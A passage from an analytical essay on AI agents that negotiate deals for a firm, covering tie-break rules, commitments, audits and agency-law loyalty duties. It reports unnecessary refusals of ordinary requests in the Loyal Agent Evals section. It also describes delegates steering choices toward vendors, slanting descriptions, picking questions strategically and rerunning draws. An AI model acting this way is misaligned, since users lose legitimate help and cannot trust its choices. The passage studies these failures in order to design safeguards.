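| Fixed order: service of at least 50, then price | B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 14 |
| Random draw | A, B, C or D | 4.7 | 24.1 | 21.5 on average |
| Shortlist returned to the firm | The firm chooses | 0 | 0 | 22.6 on average |

The last row assumes that the firm recognizes its best deal when it sees the list.

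Choosing the deal with the smallest maximum regret limits the firm's loss when the delegate has misjudged the firm, but it guards against weights the firm may not have. A firm with a weight of 0.6, for example, loses 3 points on C. The calculation also depends on every offer, including ones nobody will sign.

A fixed order of priorities is easier to explain. But if price comes strictly first, one extra point on price outweighs any difference in service between admissible deals, which hardly suits a firm that wants service to count for at least 30%. A minimum service score makes the order more sensible, but somebody has to set it, and the result depends on where it is set. If the minimum is 50, the cheapest qualifying deal is B. At 60 it is C, and at 80 it is D. A delegate that knows this vendor earns most on service-heavy contracts could therefore set the minimum at 80 and commit to D before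 the vendor has offered anything. The firm should either choose the rule itself or have the delegate commit to one before the delegate knows who the vendor will be.

A random draw takes the choice away from the delegate, as long as the delegate doesn't control the draw, but the firm sometimes gets a deal that suits it badly. Drawing between only B and C is better for the firm at every weight than drawing from all four deals, by 2.0 to 2.3 points on average, so the bounded-regret test should come before the draw. This comparison assumes that utility is a weighted sum. Bonatti and colleagues propose axioms for incomplete preferences under which someone who can't rank any of the four deals against another also has no strict preference between the two draws.

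If the delegate returns the whole shortlist, it has no tie to break. Bonatti and colleagues point out that the user can also apply knowledge nobody thought to formalize in advance. The firm might remember, for example, that it plans to replace half its machines next year. But the firm has to spend time comparing the deals, which becomes impractical when a hundred or more pass. If the delegate cuts those to five, it is choosing again. It can also slant its descriptions, as Grok did with sponsored flights, so the firm should see the vendor's own terms in an order the delegate didn't choose.

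### How to verify a commitment

For a single firm, an ordinary time-stamped record may be enough. The delegate sends its rule to the firm before it contacts the vendor, and the firm keeps the message. A copy in the delegate's own log is weaker evidence, because whoever controls the log can rewrite it.

Verification is harder when rules are secret, and a developer may not want to reveal its rule, or the firm may not want an outside auditor to read its priorities. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes tools for this problem, mainly for government decisions such as tax audits and visa lotteries. They are meant to let people verify that an agency used the same rule for everyone and fixed it before it knew whom the rule would affect. Otherwise, a corrupt tax authority could pick the people it wanted to audit, guess what their returns would look like and write a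 rule that selects them. Similarly, a delegate that writes its rule after learning the vendor's margins can write one that selects the deal it already wanted.

The basic tool is a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. A program takes the file containing the rule and computes a short string and an opening key. The delegate publishes the string and keeps the file and key secret. In practice, nobody can work out the rule from the string or find a different rule that matches it. After the deal, the delegate reveals the file and key, and anyone can check that they match the string. If the delegate refuses or claims to have lost the key, the firm knows that something is wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could then assume the worst about the missing file.

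A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that the delegate followed its rule without revealing the rule, the offers it received or the deal it signed. The delegate commits to each of the three separately, then proves that applying the rule to those offers produces that deal. A program must be able to reproduce the choice exactly, so any judgment a language model makes, such as a service score, has to be recorded as a fixed input.

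The proof covers only the offers the delegate entered, so it leaves out any offer the delegate withheld. It also doesn't show that the rule was a good one, since a delegate that committed to putting service first can still give a valid proof that D follows from that rule.

Random draws need a further safeguard, because a program can repeat a draw until it produces a favored result. With four deals, ten attempts give a 94% chance that D comes up at least once. Kroll and colleagues recommend computing every random choice from one recorded number, the *seed*, so that others can replay the draw. The seed should combine several sources that no single party controls, such as a public service that publishes random numbers, a number chosen by the firm and a fixed identifier like the contract number. The delegate must also number the deals before the seed is known. If it makes several draws, it must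 fix their order too, or it could match favorable results to particular contracts. Kroll and colleagues cite a real case of tampering, in which an employee of an American lottery association installed software on the system that ran its drawings and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

### Loyal Agent Evals

An auditor can check a delegate against its commitments only if someone has written them down. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, uses two files for this. One is a contract listing the provider's duties, such as carrying out authorized tasks, staying within the user's instructions and disclosing conflicts of interest. The other records the user's spending limits, approved vendors, exclusions, preferences and how much the delegate may do without asking. An auditor can check a purchase against a $200 limit much more easily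 than against an instruction to act in the user's interest.

Greenwood tested the idea on 47 scenarios, 40 with a consumer as the principal and seven with a business. In each one, GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, received the duties and permissions in its system prompt and answered one request. Seven rule-based programs checked for specific behavior, such as whether the reply asked for confirmation before a purchase. A language model then judged whether the whole reply matched a description of what a loyal agent should do.

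| Check | Consumer scenarios passed | Business scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment by a language model | 33 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Gives the user a chance to confirm | 40 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Not influenced by a vendor's payment | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Negotiates properly with another loyal agent | – | 1 of 1 |

The third row is the most relevant to tie-breaks, but it rests on only three scenarios. A delegate that gave in to the vendor's payment half the time would still pass all three one time in eight. In the much larger flight experiment, however, telling GPT-5.1 to act only in the customer's interest mostly backfired.

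The only negotiation scenario involved no bargaining. The model was asked to negotiate with a seller whose agent also owed a duty of loyalty, and it answered with a list of steps, such as asking the other agent to disclose conflicts of interest. The perfect score for confirmation is less impressive than it looks because it includes replies in which the model refused the request and had nothing to confirm.

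All seven failures in the overall judgment were unnecessary refusals. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model replied that valuations were outside its authorization, and it also refused to recommend a restaurant. It apparently read a list of approved vendors as a list of everything it was allowed to do. Written duties can therefore make a delegate less useful unless they also make clear what it should do.

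An earlier version of the software made a mistake that any auditor could repeat. One scenario, in which a user asked which project management tool to sign up for, was supposed to test whether the model would disclose a referral commission. But the scenario gave the scoring program no information about any payment, so the program found no sign of one and recorded a pass. The current version marks such cases as not applicable. Greenwood acknowledges that, among other limits, the evaluation can't detect incentives a model picked up in training or loyalty that fades over a long exchange. The evaluation also didn't test a rule for choosing among several offers that all meet the user's conditions. The preferences file could hold such a rule, so it would be a natural place for the commitments described here.

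### A delegate that chooses its questions

A delegate that follows its rule exactly can still influence the result through the questions it asks the firm beforehand. Suppose the firm's weight on price is 0.6, although the firm has never worked this out, and the delegate has committed to choosing the deal with the smallest maximum regret.

If the delegate asks whether price matters at least as much as service, the firm says yes. That leaves only A and B undominated, because C ties with B at a weight of 0.5 and is worse at every higher weight. The maximum regrets of A and B are now 5.0 and 3.0, so the delegate signs B and the vendor earns 14.

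A delegate that favors the vendor could instead ask whether price could ever count for more than 65% of the decision. The firm truthfully says no, and the range becomes 0.3 to 0.65. C still has the smallest maximum regret, so the delegate signs C and the vendor earns 22. The firm is 3 points worse off than it would have been with B, but the record looks good because the delegate asked a relevant question, reduced C's maximum regret from 9.0 to 5.5 and followed its rule.

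The firm can prevent some of this by having the delegate commit to its questions too, either as a fixed list or as a rule for choosing the next one. The delegate should also ask them before the offers come in. If it doesn't know what the vendor will offer, it will find it harder to predict which answers will help it, though it may know which kinds of contract usually pay vendors best. But questions asked in advance can't focus on the choices that turn out to matter, so the firm has to answer more of them.

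A tester could also run a swap test on the delegate's questions. If the delegate asks about the lower end of the range when the vendor earns more on B, and about the upper end when the vendor earns more on C, the vendor's margins are influencing the questions. There appears to be no published test of this kind.

### Offers designed for the rule

A counterparty that knows the rule can choose its offers accordingly. If the delegate always signs the deal with the smallest maximum regret, and the firm's weight is again anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the vendor can change the result as follows.

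| Deals the vendor offers | Deal the delegate signs | Vendor's margin |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | 14 |
| A, B, C, D | C | 22 |
| A, D, E | E | 45 |

Adding D to the first list earns the vendor 8 more, although the delegate doesn't sign D. A firm that cares mostly about service would do so well under D that B's maximum regret rises from 6.0 to 11.1, while C's stays at 9.0.

In the last row, the vendor offers two lopsided deals, A and D, and a third, E, that is mediocre at every weight. Neither A nor D dominates E, and E has the lowest maximum regret of the three. The delegate therefore signs E, the deal that pays the vendor most, even though at every possible weight at least one of A and D is better for the firm. A disloyal delegate could get the same result by withholding B and C.

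Other rules have similar weaknesses. A vendor that knows the delegate will sign the cheapest deal with a service score of at least 50 has no reason to offer 55. If the delegate instead picks at random from the undominated deals, the vendor can offer near-copies of its favorite. Adding four variations on D, each trading a point or two of price for service or the reverse, raises the chance of signing D or a near-copy from 25% to 62.5%. The firm can block this by drawing a weight at random instead of a deal, then signing the best deal for that weight. The same four variations then raise the chance only from 30% to 31%.

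Keeping the rule secret helps, and a cryptographic commitment lets the delegate fix its rule without showing it to the vendor. But the delegate may tell the vendor the rule, as models in Liu's benchmark revealed the principal's limit. A vendor that negotiates with the same delegate every month can also work out the rule from the results. Returning the shortlist to the firm is the safest option here, because a person who sees only A, D and E can ask for something in between. A commitment could also require the delegate to ask, for instance by requesting a quote for at least one balanced package.

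### Deals that a rigid rule would miss

A strict rule can also make the delegate turn down a deal that both sides would prefer. Suppose the vendor offers D with the 20-point discount, and the rule is to sign the cheapest deal with a service score of at least 50. The delegate has to sign B, although at a weight of 0.6 both the firm and the vendor would do better with discounted D. Choosing the deal with the smallest maximum regret would select discounted D. But no rule based only on price and service can account for other benefits, such as a replacement machine during repairs.

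Human agents can use their judgment in such cases. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells an agent to spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day. The postal service charges $75 and UPS charges $95. If the postal service has been unreliable lately, the law would probably treat UPS as a reasonable choice, because an agent's authority includes what it reasonably understands the task to require. An agent bound to pick the cheapest service would have to use the postal service despite the risk of a late delivery.

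A sensible compromise is to let the delegate propose and explain exceptions but leave approval to the firm, since a delegate that can approve its own exceptions isn't really bound by the rule. If exceptions are rare, the firm can look at each one closely.

### The duty of loyalty

Agency law instead restricts what an agent may gain from its position. Riedl and Desai summarize the rules in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential guide to American agency law. The agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything it does within the relationship, and it may not use its position to obtain a material benefit for itself. One reason for this duty is that a principal can't spell out every wish in advance.

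For example, a principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for $10,000 and keeps the difference. The principal receives what it ordered at the price it expected to pay, but the agent has still broken its duty to the principal.

The principal doesn't have to show a loss, either. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, give the example of a lawyer who breaches the duty by trading shares on information learned while representing a client, even if the client suffers no harm.

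This would help the firm in the five-deal example, because the firm can't prove that D was worse for it than B without showing how much weight it puts on price. Suppose the vendor secretly pays the delegate's developer 10% of its margin, which comes to 4.0 on D and 1.4 on B. If the developer owed the firm a duty of loyalty, the firm would only have to prove that the developer took the payment without the firm's consent. The evidence would come from contracts and accounts instead of hundreds of tie-breaks.

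The rule against secret profit doesn't cover every kind of disloyalty. A delegate may favor the vendor because of something it learned in training, without anyone paying for it. The broader duty to act for the principal's benefit would still apply in principle, but the firm would again have to prove disloyalty from the deals themselves. The developer may also benefit indirectly, for instance if it owns shares in the vendor.

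### Disclosure, consent and removing the payment

An agent can usually accept a benefit if the principal knows about it and agrees. Genasci Smith and colleagues would therefore require the companies behind AI agents to disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and similar arrangements that could influence an agent's choices. They would also require the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions and before any use of the user's data for other purposes.

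However, they doubt that disclosure is enough. It works only for people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative if they object, and users may never see the options their agent rejected. The e-book experiment supports this doubt, since a "Sponsored" label and a warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. A business with a purchasing department may do better, but even a well-informed buyer who knows there is a commission can't tell from that alone whether it influenced the choice of D.

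They would therefore also forbid companies to steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. This rule would cover a travel agent that books an expensive partner hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones. But the firm would still have to show that D undermined its interests, which is the same problem as before.

Changing the payment avoids that problem. If the developer receives 10% of the vendor's margin, it earns between 1.0 on deal A and 4.0 on deal D, so its slack under the dominance test is 3.0. Its slack is zero if it instead receives a flat fee of 2 whichever deal the delegate signs, or if it passes every commission on to the firm. A flat fee paid only when a deal is signed still gives the developer a reason to prefer a bad deal to none, but a subscription paid by the firm would not.

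How much this would achieve for AI delegates is uncertain. It would remove the developer's reason to write instructions that favor sponsors, but would not undo a preference the model already has.

### Who would owe the duty

The argument for extending the duty of loyalty to AI delegates is that they occupy the same position as human agents. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds one offer at $425 and another at $450, and takes the more expensive one because the agent's developer has an arrangement with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty. Riedl and Desai argue that the usual aims of AI training, to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, don't adequately cover this case. The agent did buy the item within the user's budget, and the user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

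The software can't sensibly owe the duty. Riedl and Desai note that an agency relationship requires the agent's consent, and that human agents face financial and even criminal penalties that don't work on software. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that an AI agent is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages with. They would place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy it.

Existing law probably doesn't impose this duty automatically. In their view, courts are unlikely to treat those companies as the user's agents, because agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. They therefore want Congress to create the duty by statute, but only for tasks in which an AI agent acts with authority the user has delegated. It would first apply in consumer finance and healthcare, where professionals already owe similar duties. The firm with the maintenance contract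 would have to wait for the duty to be extended, or negotiate it for itself.

A draft bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026 would address part of the problem. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, it would require providers of AI agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission and would ban conduct that benefits the agent "to the detriment of the user." If courts read that phrase as requiring proof of harm, the ban would be weaker than the traditional rule against secret profit and hard to apply to a choice among undominated deals.

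A contract could create a duty of loyalty without new legislation, but AI companies seldom offer such a contract. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted this duty. OpenAI's agreement for business customers goes further and states that the company and the customer are not each other's agents. Greenwood regards this as ordinary risk management, since the full liability of an agent could be commercially unworkable for a company with many millions of users.

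Companies that build specialized delegates on top of these models can still accept narrower duties in their own terms. Legal software providers often agree to act as a law firm's confidential agent, because otherwise the firm's clients could lose the legal privilege that protects their communications. Software companies can therefore accept an agent's obligations when customers insist, although the obligations in this case mostly concern confidentiality rather than commissions. Greenwood also warns that a published list of duties is not contractually binding unless the provider includes it in the user agreement.

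Enforcement would remain difficult in either case. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect few effective private lawsuits, because users can't see the steering and each user usually loses little. A firm that negotiates its own contract with the delegate's developer can make enforcement easier by asking for the right to inspect any payments the developer receives from vendors. The request would not be unusual, since providers of legal software already give customers audit rights over their data.
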